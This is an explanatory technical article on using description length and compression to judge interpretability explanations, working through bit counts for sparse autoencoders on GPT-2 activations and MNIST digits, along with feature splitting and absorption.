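# Description length and compression as measures of how good an explanation of a neural network is

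## Description length, codes and what is being explained

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of additions and multiplications. An automatic training procedure sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that control this arithmetic, so even the engineers who built the network cannot read off how it reaches its answers. Interpretability research tries to work this out. Its explanations include inventories of the concepts a network represents, diagrams of the parts that carry out one task, and sentences describing what a single component responds to. Researchers usually have more than one explanation of the same thing and must decide which is better.

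One family of proposals measures the quality of an explanation by its length. On this view, an explanation is good if it lets a receiver reproduce what the network does, up to a stated error, from a small number of bits. That number is the description length, and it is only meaningful relative to a coding scheme that the sender and receiver have agreed on beforehand. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the explanation with the smallest total description length. It comes from statistics and communication theory and is considerably older than the networks researchers now apply it to.

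### Activations, features and the sparse autoencoder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, and these vectors are called its activations. Image models do the same for small patches of a picture. In GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, such a vector has 768 entries. Reading the entries one at a time doesn't help much, because a single entry typically helps represent many unrelated concepts. Researchers call such an entry polysemantic, and an entry that represents only one concept monosemantic.

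The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a popular tool for getting from the first kind of unit to something closer to the second. It has two parts. An encoder takes an activation x and computes a long list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero. A decoder holds a dictionary, that is, a large set of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each as long as x, and adds them up in the proportions that the coefficients give:

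x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D

Training adjusts both parts so that the rebuilt vector x̂ is close to x, while a penalty on the size of the coefficients pushes most of them to zero. A feature is one dictionary direction together with the inputs on which its coefficient is not zero, and L0 is the average number of features active per token. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) use an open-source SAE for one layer of GPT-2 as an example. The SAE has 25,000 features, about 65 of which are active at a time. They note that such features are not guaranteed to be the "true" factors behind the data.

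The obvious way to test a dictionary is to show people, or another language model, the inputs on which a feature is active and ask whether they see a common thread. Ayonrinde and colleagues object that these ratings are expensive, partly subjective and not differentiable, so a training procedure cannot work out which small change to the dictionary would raise the rating. Most researchers therefore use L0, the number of active features, and assume that fewer active features are easier to interpret. But a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation in the dataset achieves the optimal L0 of exactly 1, even though it is just a copy of the data. Counting bits avoids this problem because the total includes the bits needed to identify one entry in an enormous dictionary. It also requires no ratings, although whether people understand the shorter description any better has to be tested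 experimentally.

### Codes, probabilities and entropy

A code gives each possible message its own string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword. If several messages are sent in a row without separators, the receiver has to be able to tell where each one ends. The usual solution is a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. For example, the messages a, b and c could have the codewords 0, 10 and 11.

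A code can have only a few short codewords, because a codeword of length L uses up 2^(−L) of a total of 1. The three codewords above use 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which leaves no room for a fourth. Probabilities must also sum to 1, so every probability distribution has a matching code, and vice versa. Under the matching code, an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. An event of probability 1/2 takes one bit, an event of probability 1/8 takes three, and a one-in-a-thousand event takes just under ten. Choosing a code therefore amounts to assuming that some messages are more probable, and shortening their codewords at the expense of the others. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls this correspondence between codes and distributions the most important observation of his tutorial.

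The average cost under the matching code is the entropy. For a variable that is on with probability p and off otherwise, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a feature is active on one token in ten, encoding "on" takes −log₂ 0.1 = 3.322 bits and is needed a tenth of the time, so it contributes 0.332 bits per token. Encoding "off" takes −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits and is needed nine times in ten, so it contributes 0.137. The sum is H(0.1) = 0.469 bits per token. A sender can't transmit a fraction of a bit, but can encode a thousand tokens together in about 469 bits, with rounding adding at most one bit to the whole message. A feature that is on half the time takes a full bit per token, while one that is on one time in a hundred takes only 0.081.

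These bit counts apply when the code fits the data. If sender and receiver had wrongly assumed that the one-in-ten feature was active on one token in a hundred, they would have needed 0.677 bits per token on average. No mismatched code averages fewer bits than the entropy.

Grünwald shows by counting that no code can compress most strings by much. Few strings are short, so few long strings can have short descriptions. For a string of fair coin tosses, the chance that a given code saves more than 20 bits is below one in a million. The argument assumes that the code was fixed before anyone saw the data, because afterwards it is always possible to design a code that gives the observed string the codeword "1". Anyone who quotes an impressive bit count for a neural network should therefore be able to say when they chose the code and on what data.

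### Two-part codes and the MDL principle

In the oldest form of MDL, the sender transmits a model H first and then the data D, encoded with the help of that model. The best model is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L stands for length in bits. If the model assigns probabilities to data, the second term is simply −log₂ P(D | H).

A small example, adapted from one of Grünwald's, shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose a sender must transmit a string of 10,000 bits to a receiver who already knows its length. The string repeats 0001, except that ten bits have flipped. The sender has at least four options.

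| What the sender transmits | Model (bits) | Data given the model (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw string | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| "A quarter of the bits are 1s", then the string in the matching code | 13 | about 8,110 | about 8,120 |
| "Repeat 0001", then a list of exceptions | 9 | 141 | 150 |
| The whole string as the model (full memorisation) | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

In the third row, stating that the pattern has length 4 takes 5 bits, because a standard code for whole numbers uses 2 log₂ k + 1 bits for the number k. The pattern itself takes another 4 bits, and the number of exceptions takes 7.6 bits by the same formula. Each exception is a position between 1 and 10,000, which takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. Full memorisation leaves no errors to correct, but it only moves the 10,000 bits from one column to the other. The statement about the share of 1s is true and takes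 few bits to state, but it misses most of the structure.

The totals also depend on the code for the exceptions. With 750 flipped bits instead of ten, listing their positions would take nearly 10,000 bits, and the rule would barely beat sending the raw string. If the sender instead assumed that each bit had a 0.075 probability of being flipped, and used a code matched to that probability, the same string, with the same rule and exceptions, would take fewer than 3,900 bits.

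According to Grünwald, there is only one reasonable choice of L(D | H), the length of the data given the model, when the model assigns probabilities. But the crude two-part principle leaves open the choice of L(H), the length of the model itself, and a given model can be long under one code and short under another. Later versions of MDL reduce this freedom by giving a whole family of models a single code, which compresses any data that some member of the family fits well. The description length added by such a family depends on how many different patterns it can fit, not just on how many parameters it has. Grünwald cites an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt (2000) on two laws of perception, Stevens' and Fechner's, each with two free parameters. When they fitted both laws to small samples generated from Fechner's law, Stevens' law fitted better in 67% of the trials.

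Grünwald describes MDL as a strategy for learning from limited data, which can be sensible even when the process that produced the data is very complicated. He rejects the common reading of MDL as a belief that simple models are more likely to be true. So a short description of a neural network's activations does not necessarily describe how the network produced them.

### The shortest possible program

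One might hope to escape the choice of code by allowing every conceivable description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then halts. The first million digits of π have a low complexity, because a short program generates them. The definition depends on a reference language, but for any two general-purpose languages the two lengths differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. For long strings the constant hardly matters; for small samples it can decide which explanation wins. A more serious obstacle is that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable: no program can take an arbitrary string and return the shortest program for it. Every practical score therefore uses a restricted code, weak enough that somebody can actually compute the shortest description within it. The price is that some regularities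 stay invisible. A code that knows only repeating patterns and biased coins would treat the digits of π as noise. (What uncomputability means for someone who has to check an explanation is a later topic.)

### Rate, distortion and a fixed tolerance

The codes described so far return the data exactly. People seldom want this for activations, because activations are real numbers and an arbitrary real number has no finite description. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) stated the problem of communication as reproducing a message "either exactly or approximately". Approximate, or lossy, coding is measured by its rate, the number of bits used per item, and its distortion, the error that remains after decoding. For example, a sender can encode a number between 0 and 1 by dividing the interval into equal cells and transmitting which cell the number falls in. Eight bits give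 256 cells and an error of at most 1/512, and each additional bit halves the worst-case error.

Rate without distortion is useless as a score, because an empty description takes zero bits and would score best. Even with both, it is hard to rank a description that takes 1,000 bits and leaves an error of 5% against one that takes 800 bits and leaves 9%. Researchers usually fix a tolerance ε in advance and look for the shortest description whose error stays below it. Ayonrinde and colleagues define the description length of activations this way, and they allow error to be measured either as the distance between x and x̂ or as the damage to the network's predictions when x̂ replaces x. The second measure is closer to what interpretability researchers mean by faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation reproduces what the network computes. A small distance does not guarantee small damage,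 so the choice of measure can change the ranking.

The alternative is to stay lossless and pay for the errors in bits, like the exceptions in the table above.

### From statistics to dictionaries

Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978, inspired by Kolmogorov's work and Akaike's method of model selection. Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published a closely related principle, minimum message length, in 1968. In 1984 Rissanen added prequential codes, which send the data in pieces and encode each piece with a model fitted to the pieces already sent. The receiver can repeat the fitting, so the sender doesn't have to transmit the model. The survey *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) names Grünwald's 2007 textbook as the major reference for the theory, and *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) covers more recent developments.

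In 1993, Hinton and Zemel's *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* applied description length to neural networks. It describes a sender who transmits images using a network's hidden units, the units between input and output. The description has three parts: the activities of the hidden units, the corrections to the reconstructed image, and the weights that reconstruct it, which are sent only once. Hinton and Zemel ignored the weights because their share becomes negligible with enough data. On small images of curves, a network with four groups of six hidden units, one active per group, needed about 7 bits for the code and 18 for the corrections, or 25 in total. A single group of 24 units with one active at a time needed only 4 bits for the code but 36 for the corrections, or 40 in total.

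Zemel and Hinton's companion paper, *Developing Population Codes By Minimizing Description Length*, changed how the sender communicates the hidden activities. A sender who transmits each activity separately repeats any information that two units share, which pushes training towards units that vary independently. Zemel and Hinton instead gave each unit a position in an imaginary space and let the sender transmit only the centre of a bump of activity. With this scheme, training produced groups of units with highly correlated activities. Minimizing description length therefore led to nearly opposite representations under the two coding schemes.

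*An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (Ramírez and Sapiro, 2011) extended the description-length approach to dictionaries. It models a signal as y = Da + e, where D is the dictionary, a the sparse coefficients and e the error. This is the decoder equation of an SAE with an error term added. Earlier methods for cleaning up noisy images required the user to set the size of the dictionary, the sparsity and several other constants by hand. Ramírez and Sapiro instead chose the number of dictionary entries and the number in use by minimizing the combined code length of the coefficients, the dictionary and the error. As a sanity check, they also required this total to be shorter than a raw description of the data. More recently, Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, approach the same trade-off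 through a probabilistic model of which entries are used to represent the data.

### Four things to describe

It was clear what data Ramírez and Sapiro were describing, but with a neural network there are at least four candidates. A description of its activations lets the receiver rebuild the vectors that the network computes on some set of inputs, which is the SAE's task. A description of its weights lets the receiver rebuild the network, or a close substitute, and run it on new inputs. A description of its behaviour covers only the outputs, for instance that the network answers correctly in at least nine cases out of ten. A description of when one feature fires, such as a label or a written sentence, helps the receiver predict which inputs activate that feature. The number of bits needed for one of these descriptions can't be used as the number needed for another. For example, renumbering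 a network's hidden units changes the list of its weights but not its outputs, and a short label for one feature in a dictionary of 25,000 does not describe the other 24,999.

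## Counting the bits of a sparse dictionary

Anyone who trains a dictionary has to decide in advance how many directions it will contain. With too few, one direction has to stand for several concepts, while with too many, training may split a single concept into several narrow variants. In May 2023 a team at the AI company Anthropic suggested that counting bits might reveal the right number.

### Features as the simplest factorization

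Bricken, Batson and colleagues (2023), in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, admitted that they had no satisfactory definition of a feature, although features were central to their research. They wondered whether they could define features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". Let each row of a matrix A hold the activations for one token. A factorization approximates A by a product SD, where each row of S holds the coefficients for one token and each row of D is a dictionary direction. This is the decoder equation of an SAE, written for all tokens at once. The simplest factorization is the one with the least "total information", which is the number of bits needed to describe S and D together.

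To measure total information, the team sorted the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins, treated the share of entries in each bin as a probability p, and added up −log₂ p over all entries. If 95% of the entries of S are zero, each zero takes about 0.07 bits, while an entry from a bin that holds one in a thousand entries takes about ten bits. Sparser codes therefore take fewer bits. A larger dictionary takes more bits because D has more rows, but it may also allow a sparser S, so the best size depends on how these two effects balance.

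The team tested the measure on synthetic data whose true factors they knew. They generated sparse vectors with a fixed number of nonzero entries, randomly projected them into 32 dimensions, and tried to recover the original factors with many combinations of dictionary size and sparsity penalty. When they plotted reconstruction error against total information, the solutions dipped and turned back, or "bounced", where the dictionary size matched the true number of factors. Dictionaries of that size gave the best trade-offs between error and information, and their directions matched the true ones most closely.

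Synthetic data are built with a known number of factors, but the activations of a language model may not have a true number. Bricken and colleagues wrote that a bounce in real data would be significant evidence for "real features", but they did not report finding one. They presented the note as an informal sketch and expected to change the exact measure. By October, dictionary size had become a practical question. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a single layer of 512 neurons. They had first looked for an information-based metric to tell them whether an SAE was working, and said of their search for a metric that they had "yet to find anything satisfactory".

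### A sender, a friend and a tolerance

Ayonrinde and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for choosing among SAEs. In their setup, a sender wants to give a friend the activations x to within a tolerance ε. The sender runs each activation through the encoder and transmits the coefficients z. The sender also transmits the decoder once for the whole dataset, and the friend uses it to compute x̂ from z. The encoder adds nothing to the description length because the friend never runs it.

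This is a two-part code with the decoder as the model, except that the sender never corrects the remaining error. In the forum post that preceded their paper, Ayonrinde and colleagues assume, as Hinton and Zemel did, that the dataset is large enough to make the decoder's share of the bits negligible. From then on they count only the coefficients, whereas the Anthropic team had counted both matrices.

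The friend receives numbers and directions, but no words. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are typically in natural language, and that somebody would still have to work out what each feature responds to. Their bit count doesn't include this labelling.

They also don't accept every short description. A powerful nonlinear decoder might rebuild the activations from fewer bits, but the effect of one coefficient could then depend on all the others, and nobody can keep track of the more than 312 million pairs that 25,000 features form. They therefore require independent additivity, which means that a person must be able to understand each feature alone, and the explanation of a sum must be the sum of the explanations. With a linear decoder, each active feature adds its own vector to x̂ regardless of the other features. The requirement also makes the description length of a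 set of features the sum of their separate description lengths. The score thus reflects the limits of human memory through a restriction on the code, without any measurement of those limits.

The selection procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a measure of error and a tolerance ε.
2. Train a set of SAEs of different widths and sparsities that stay within the tolerance.
3. Round the coefficients more and more coarsely until the error exceeds the tolerance. This shows how many bits a coefficient needs.
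4. For each feature, find how often each rounded value occurs, including zero, and compute the entropy of that distribution. Add up the entropies of all features.
5. Select the SAE with the smallest sum.

Step 3 improves on a histogram with a fixed number of bins because it ties the rounding to the error the user will accept. Ayonrinde and colleagues used the same rounding for every feature. A reader of the forum post suggested giving fewer bits to features that the network might use only as on-off switches. Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that the entropy in step 4 already reflects some of this, since a feature with only two values never takes more than one bit per token.

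The same reader asked whether one SAE might be better at a loose tolerance and another at a strict one. Ayonrinde and colleagues expected something like this with a constant precision but had not tested it rigorously. If this happens, the dictionary that the procedure finds is best for the chosen ε but may not be best for another. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which applies the same approach to DINOv3, an image model, compares its codes at a distortion of 0.2.

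The procedure also takes a lot of compute, because every candidate SAE has to be fully trained before the procedure can choose among them. Ayonrinde and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that later work could include the entropy in the training objective.

### The GPT-2 example

Step 4 requires the distribution of every feature's values. For a quick estimate without it, Ayonrinde and colleagues give an approximate upper bound on the bits per token:

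DL ≤ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Here B is the number of bits for one nonzero coefficient, and log₂ D is the number needed to say which of the D features it belongs to. They apply the bound to an SAE that Joseph Bloom trained on layer 8 of GPT-2, with L0 = 65 and D = 25,000. They set B to 7, which is 8-bit rounding without the sign, because an SAE's coefficients are never negative. The result is

65 × (7 + 14.61) ≈ 1,405 bits per token

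The dictionary size is rounded. Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page, for the layer 0 SAE in the same series, lists 24,576 features. Using that number would lower the total by less than two bits.

The sender could instead skip the SAE and transmit the 768 entries of the activation directly. At 7 bits each, this takes 5,376 bits per token, nearly four times as many. Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that the SAE compresses the activations, and they suggest that it can do so because the true features behind the data are themselves sparse. On their own assumptions, the figure of 5,376 bits is slightly too low, because raw activations can be negative. Adding a sign bit to each entry brings it to 6,144 bits.

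The formula also shows how many extra dictionary entries a sparser code can justify. Removing one of the 65 active features saves 21.6 bits, so the change shortens the description as long as the dictionary grows to no more than about 31,600 entries, an increase of 26%. The dictionary can grow far more when few features are active. Going from two active features to one would shorten the description even if the dictionary grew from 25,000 entries to nearly 80 billion, because log₂ D grows very slowly and no other term in the formula increases with dictionary size.

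Ayonrinde and colleagues stop at the bound. Their published figures allow several further sums, which are not theirs but follow from standard coding theory.

This SAE needs fewer than 1,405 bits per token. Sending a separate 14.61-bit index for each active feature also encodes the order of the features, which doesn't matter because the decoder only adds the vectors up. The 65 features can be ordered in 65! ways, so the sender wastes log₂ 65! ≈ 302 bits on each token. Numbering all possible sets of 65 features out of 25,000 and sending the number of the right one takes 648 bits. The coefficients take another 65 × 7 = 455 bits, which brings the total down to about 1,103 bits.

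The sender can get this saving by encoding each feature separately. If every feature were active equally often, on 65 out of 25,000 tokens, its on-off state would have an entropy of 0.026 bits per token. All 25,000 features would take 652 bits per token, or about 1,107 with the coefficients. In practice, some features are much more common than others, which lowers the entropy further. Step 4 of the procedure would therefore give a considerably better result for the SAE than the quick formula.

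### A dictionary that copies the data

The sparsest dictionary has a separate entry for every activation and an L0 of 1. To estimate its description length, Ayonrinde and colleagues set D to 50,257¹²⁸, the number of possible sequences of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. They report 13,993 bits per token, ten times as many as for the SAE.

Their formula gives a different bound, 1 × (7 + 1,999) = 2,006 bits, because log₂ D is 128 × log₂ 50,257 ≈ 1,999. A reader of the forum post also arrived at 1,999 and asked where 13,993 came from. Ayonrinde replied that the team had multiplied 1,999 by 7, the number of bits in a coefficient. But the sender names the entry once and sends its coefficient once, so the two bit counts should be added. Ayonrinde also correctly pointed out that even 1,999 exceeds the SAE's 1,405. However, the SAE's advantage falls from a factor of ten to 1.4, and the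 extreme dictionary now needs far fewer bits than the dense activations, which took 5,376. The forum post links to the paper by Ayonrinde and colleagues as an updated version, but the paper repeats 13,993.

The choice of D causes a more serious problem. The paper describes a dictionary with a row for each activation in the dataset, but no dataset has 50,257¹²⁸ tokens, a number with 602 digits. A dataset of 100 million tokens needs 100 million rows, so identifying one takes log₂ 100,000,000 ≈ 27 bits, and the coefficient can always be 1. If the bits needed to send the dictionary aren't counted, a dictionary that contains the entire dataset describes each activation in about one-fiftieth as many bits as the SAE, and without the SAE's error.

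So the cost of identifying an entry is not enough to rule out memorisation. It was reasonable to ignore the decoder as long as its size stayed fixed while the dataset grew, but a memorising dictionary grows with the dataset. The remedy is to count it. The SAE's dictionary has 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million weights, which take 153.6 million bits at 8 bits each. A copied activation takes 5,376 bits, as in the dense code. Spread over the tokens sent, the costs in bits per token are:

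| Tokens sent | SAE: coefficients | SAE: dictionary | SAE: total | Copy: index | Copy: dictionary | Copy: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,405 | 1,536 | 2,941 | 17 | 5,376 | 5,393 |
| 1 million | 1,405 | 154 | 1,559 | 20 | 5,376 | 5,396 |
| 100 million | 1,405 | 1.5 | about 1,407 | 27 | 5,376 | 5,403 |

Once the dictionary's bits are counted, copying always takes slightly more bits than sending the dense activations, because the sender transmits every activation anyway and then adds an index. The SAE's dictionary accounts for more than half of the total at 100,000 tokens, but only about a tenth of a percent at 100 million. The large-data assumption is therefore safe for ordinary SAEs on language models. The largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, with 131,072 features on 8 billion data points, would add less than a tenth of a bit per data point. The assumption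 becomes unsafe when a search can choose the width freely, because the search will find dictionaries for which the assumption is false.

Ayonrinde and colleagues' partial safeguard is to measure the error on test data, at least for small datasets. A copy of the training activations can't reproduce activations that it doesn't contain. A dictionary with an exact row for every possible sequence would need 50,257¹²⁸ rows, which may be what they meant by the figure. But if the tolerance is loose enough, the nearest training example may be an acceptable substitute. In a footnote to the forum post, they concede that they cannot always strictly rule out such solutions, since this depends on the tolerance and the dataset.

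Another safeguard is to make large dictionaries costly during training. Zhao and colleagues add a penalty for each dictionary entry equal to its largest coefficient on any sample. An entry that is useful on thousands of samples pays this penalty once, and so does an entry that is useful on only one. They prove that dropping an entry improves the objective if

λ₁ + λ₂ × (largest coefficient / sum of its coefficients) > 2η

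where λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of the penalties on the coefficients and on the entries, and η limits how well the entry matches the error left by the rest of the dictionary. For an entry that fires on a single sample, the ratio is 1, its highest possible value, so this is the kind of entry that the penalty removes most readily. The penalty isn't measured in bits, however, and one of their main tests used small patches of photographs with only 128 dictionary entries. It shows how to discourage memorisation, but gives no description length to compare with 1,405.

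### Comparing at equal error

Ayonrinde and colleagues call their comparison with dense activations "slightly unfair". The SAE explains only 93% of the variance of the activations, while they treat the dense code as lossless. This difference explains most of the SAE's advantage.

Suppose that the sender of the dense activations may also make an error of 7% of the variance. In Shannon's theory, a normally distributed number with variance σ² takes ½ log₂(σ²/d) bits when the receiver accepts a mean squared error of d. With d at 7% of σ², this comes to

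½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1.92 bits

instead of 7. All 768 entries together then take about 1,473 bits per token.

This is the most that the best possible code could need. For a given variance, no distribution is harder to compress than the normal one, and the sum is for 768 independent entries with equal variance. Correlations or unequal variances would lower the total. But reaching Shannon's limit requires encoding long blocks of tokens together, which is impractical. Rounding each entry separately and then applying an entropy code takes about a quarter of a bit more per entry, which brings the total to roughly 1,670 bits.

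The SAE takes 1,405 bits by the quick formula and about 1,103 with a better code for the active set. The dense code therefore needs at most 1.05 to 1.3 times as many bits as the SAE in Shannon's limit, and perhaps 1.5 times as many with simple rounding, rather than 3.8 times as many. Even these ratios may overstate the SAE's advantage, because the sender could first rotate the activations to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and spend more bits on the components with the most variance. Only a measurement on GPT-2's activations could show how many bits this would take and whether the SAE would still need fewer.

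The 7-bit precision also makes the SAE look better, because each additional bit of precision adds 768 bits per token to the dense code and only 65 to the SAE's. At 5 bits per number, the totals would be 3,840 and 1,275, and the ratio would fall to 3. The last few bits of the dense code are of no use in this comparison, because they correct errors much smaller than the SAE's own.

We can also compare the two without allowing any errors beyond rounding, as Hinton and Zemel did when they counted the bits for correcting the reconstructed image. If the SAE's errors are distributed like the activations but with 7% of their variance, correcting an entry takes 7 − 1.92 = 5.08 bits. The corrections take about 3,903 bits per token and the coefficients take 1,405, for a total of 5,308 bits, against 5,376 for the dense code. The SAE saves about 1%, or 7% with the better code for the active set. Most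 of the bits describe details that the SAE doesn't explain, which may or may not matter to the network.

A dense code wouldn't be a good explanation just because it was the shortest. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe dense activations as too entangled to interpret, yet they also say that sending them directly satisfies independent additivity. Both statements can be true if additivity only means that the decoder adds up separate contributions. In that case, neither additivity nor a low bit count guarantees that a person can understand those contributions separately.

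### Fragments, strokes and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues test their procedure in an experiment that avoids the problem of unequal error. They trained SAEs on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The images take the place of the activations, so each dictionary direction is itself a small image that anyone can look at. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the largest coefficients in each batch of examples, so the experimenter can set L0 directly. They trained most of the SAEs for more than a thousand passes through the images, but stopped earlier when an SAE began to overfit.

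They set the tolerance at a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images and compared SAEs of different widths and sparsities with the same error. Rounding each nonzero coefficient to about 5 bits changed the error by about 0.0001 on average, which was no more than the differences among the SAEs they were comparing. The description length had a minimum at an intermediate width, with different kinds of features on either side:

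- Narrow dictionaries with many active features had features that looked like small pieces of digits, or like the blurry patterns of a principal component analysis. The description length grew in proportion to L0, because most of the bits went into the values of the coefficients.
- At the minimum, the features looked like longer line segments or pen strokes, which could be part of several different digits.
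- Wide dictionaries with few active features had features that resembled whole digits from the dataset. The sender needed few coefficients but many bits to identify them.

Choosing by L0 alone would have favoured the whole digits. Strokes seem a better explanation of handwriting because writers combine them to make digits, and the procedure selected them without any information about pens or writers. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the minimum to the bounce in the Anthropic note and stress that their data are not synthetic. But the Anthropic team knew in advance the number of factors at which the bounce occurred, whereas nobody knows the true number of strokes in MNIST, so the minimum can't be checked in the same way.

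The location of the minimum also depends on leaving out the dictionary, whose bits would be spread over far fewer examples in MNIST than in the datasets used for language models. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. At 8 bits per weight, including the dictionary would add about 105 bits per image for every 1,000 features, or about 1,045 for 10,000 features. Counting these bits could only move the minimum towards narrower dictionaries. Whether the best features would still look like strokes depends on how flat the curve is around the minimum. Ayonrinde and colleagues also noticed that the description length began to rise at about the width where more features stopped firing altogether, but did not test this systematically.

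The experiment has no human ratings. Ayonrinde and colleagues looked at a random sample of features from each regime and judged the strokes to be more meaningful. Judging features this way is plausible for pictures of digits but much harder for directions inside a language model. They did not run the full procedure on a language model, and their GPT-2 example uses the quick formula on a single SAE. They also compared SAEs only with other SAEs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a principal component code or an ordinary image format would have needed fewer bits at the same error.

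## How the choice of code favours some features over others

The code that selected pen strokes from handwritten digits encodes each feature separately, as if its activity gave no information about the others. A different code could transmit the same coefficients in fewer bits, and would sometimes select a different dictionary. The effect is easiest to see with features that are either on or off, because the number of bits needed for each feature is then an entropy you can calculate by hand.

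### Independent additivity

Ayonrinde and colleagues write their requirement of independent additivity as

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

where e is the explanation and each zᵢ contains the coefficient of one feature. The meaning of the plus sign on the right depends on the kind of explanation. For activations it means adding vectors, while for words it can mean stringing adjectives together in front of a noun. The condition applies whether a researcher reads a feature as a result of the input, by looking at what activates it, or as a cause of the output, by changing its coefficient and watching what happens. In neither case should the researcher have to check what the other features are doing.

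Independent additivity is a property of the decoder, which the researcher designs. It resembles part of the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that networks represent concepts as directions that add up, but that hypothesis is about the network and may be false.

Ayonrinde and colleagues infer from additivity that the features' description lengths add up too, but this follows only if the sender encodes each feature's coefficient separately. The receiver can add up the feature vectors however the coefficients were encoded. If two features usually fire together, the sender can use one to shorten the message about the other, so the total length can be less than the sum of the features' entropies.

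The sum of the features' separate entropies is never smaller than the entropy of all the features together, and the two are equal only if the features are statistically independent. The difference, called the total correlation, is the number of bits the sender wastes by encoding the features separately. Among dictionaries that carry the same information, the sum is therefore smallest for the one whose features are closest to independent. Zemel and Hinton described the same pressure towards independence.

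### Splitting a pair of features into three

When researchers train a larger dictionary, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the example of a "math" feature that splits into "algebra", "geometry" and so on. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider such splitting desirable if it introduces a new conceptual distinction, but not if it produces dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts.

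Their toy model has two on-off concepts, A and B, with directions v_A and v_B. One dictionary contains these two directions, and both features fire when both concepts are present. The other has three features that never fire together: "A without B", "B without A", and "A and B", whose direction is v_A + v_B. Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly. The three-feature dictionary always has the lower L0, because it uses only one active feature when both concepts are present, while the other uses two.

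Suppose that A and B are each present on one token in ten. The bits then depend on how often they coincide:

| Tokens with both A and B | Two features: L0 | Two features: bits | Three features: L0 | Three features: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (A and B independent) | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.12 | 0.685 |

In the first row, the two features take 0.469 bits each. The three exclusive features fire on 9%, 9% and 1% of tokens and take 0.436, 0.436 and 0.081 bits. Splitting therefore lowers L0 but raises the bit count, though by less than 2%. In the second row, splitting reduces the bit count by more than a quarter. The bit counts are equal when A and B fire together on about 2.5% of tokens, a correlation of only 0.16.

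The bit count gives a definite rule for splitting, as Ayonrinde and colleagues claim, but the rule depends only on frequencies. A reader would probably welcome a third feature for the words "New" and "York", but a third feature may only add clutter for two topics that happen to appear together in the training data, even if the frequencies are identical. Similarly, Chanin and colleagues found separate features in one SAE for words that start with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L", and they consider this harmless because both are easy to identify. Whether one feature or two is better depends on what the researcher wants to know.

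### Absorption

A different problem arises when one concept implies another. Every bird is an animal, so a feature for animals should fire whenever a feature for birds does. Suppose 10% of all tokens are about animals, including the 2% that are about birds. The table shows how many bits each kind of token takes under three schemes.

| Features and code | No animal (90%) | Other animal (8%) | Bird (2%) | Average bits | L0 |
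|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", encoded separately | 0.18 | 3.35 | 8.97 | 0.610 | 0.12 |
| "Animal other than a bird" and "bird", encoded separately | 0.15 | 3.67 | 5.76 | 0.544 | 0.10 |
| "Animal", followed by "bird" only if "animal" is on | 0.15 | 3.64 | 5.64 | 0.541 | 0.12 |

If "animal" and "bird" have separate codes, encoding a token about a sparrow takes 5.64 bits for the bird feature and another 3.32 bits for the animal feature, even though every bird is an animal. The scheme in the second row avoids the extra bits by keeping the animal feature off whenever the bird feature fires, which is called feature absorption. The bird feature's direction must then include the animal direction to keep the reconstruction the same.

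The third row is a hierarchical code. It takes H(p_A) + p_A × H(p_B|A) bits, where p_A is the frequency of "animal" and p_B|A is the share of animals that are birds. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare it with the scheme in the second row, which they expect a conventional SAE to learn, and show that the hierarchical code always takes fewer bits. (They give its L0 as p_A + p_B|A, which would be 0.3 here. The correct value is 0.12, because the bird feature fires on 2% of all tokens, not 20%.) They leave out the scheme in the first row, in which a dictionary with a complete animal feature is scored with separate codes. That dictionary takes more bits than the one with absorption.

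Chanin and colleagues showed that ordinary SAE training produces absorption. They generated data from four orthogonal directions and trained an SAE with four features. When the directions appeared independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When the second could appear only together with the first, the SAE's first feature stopped firing when the second direction was present, and the direction of its second feature combined both. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation. At the frequencies they used, 25% for the first direction and 5% for the second, the three schemes in the table would take 1.098, 1.008 and 0.992 bits, so the ranking is the same.

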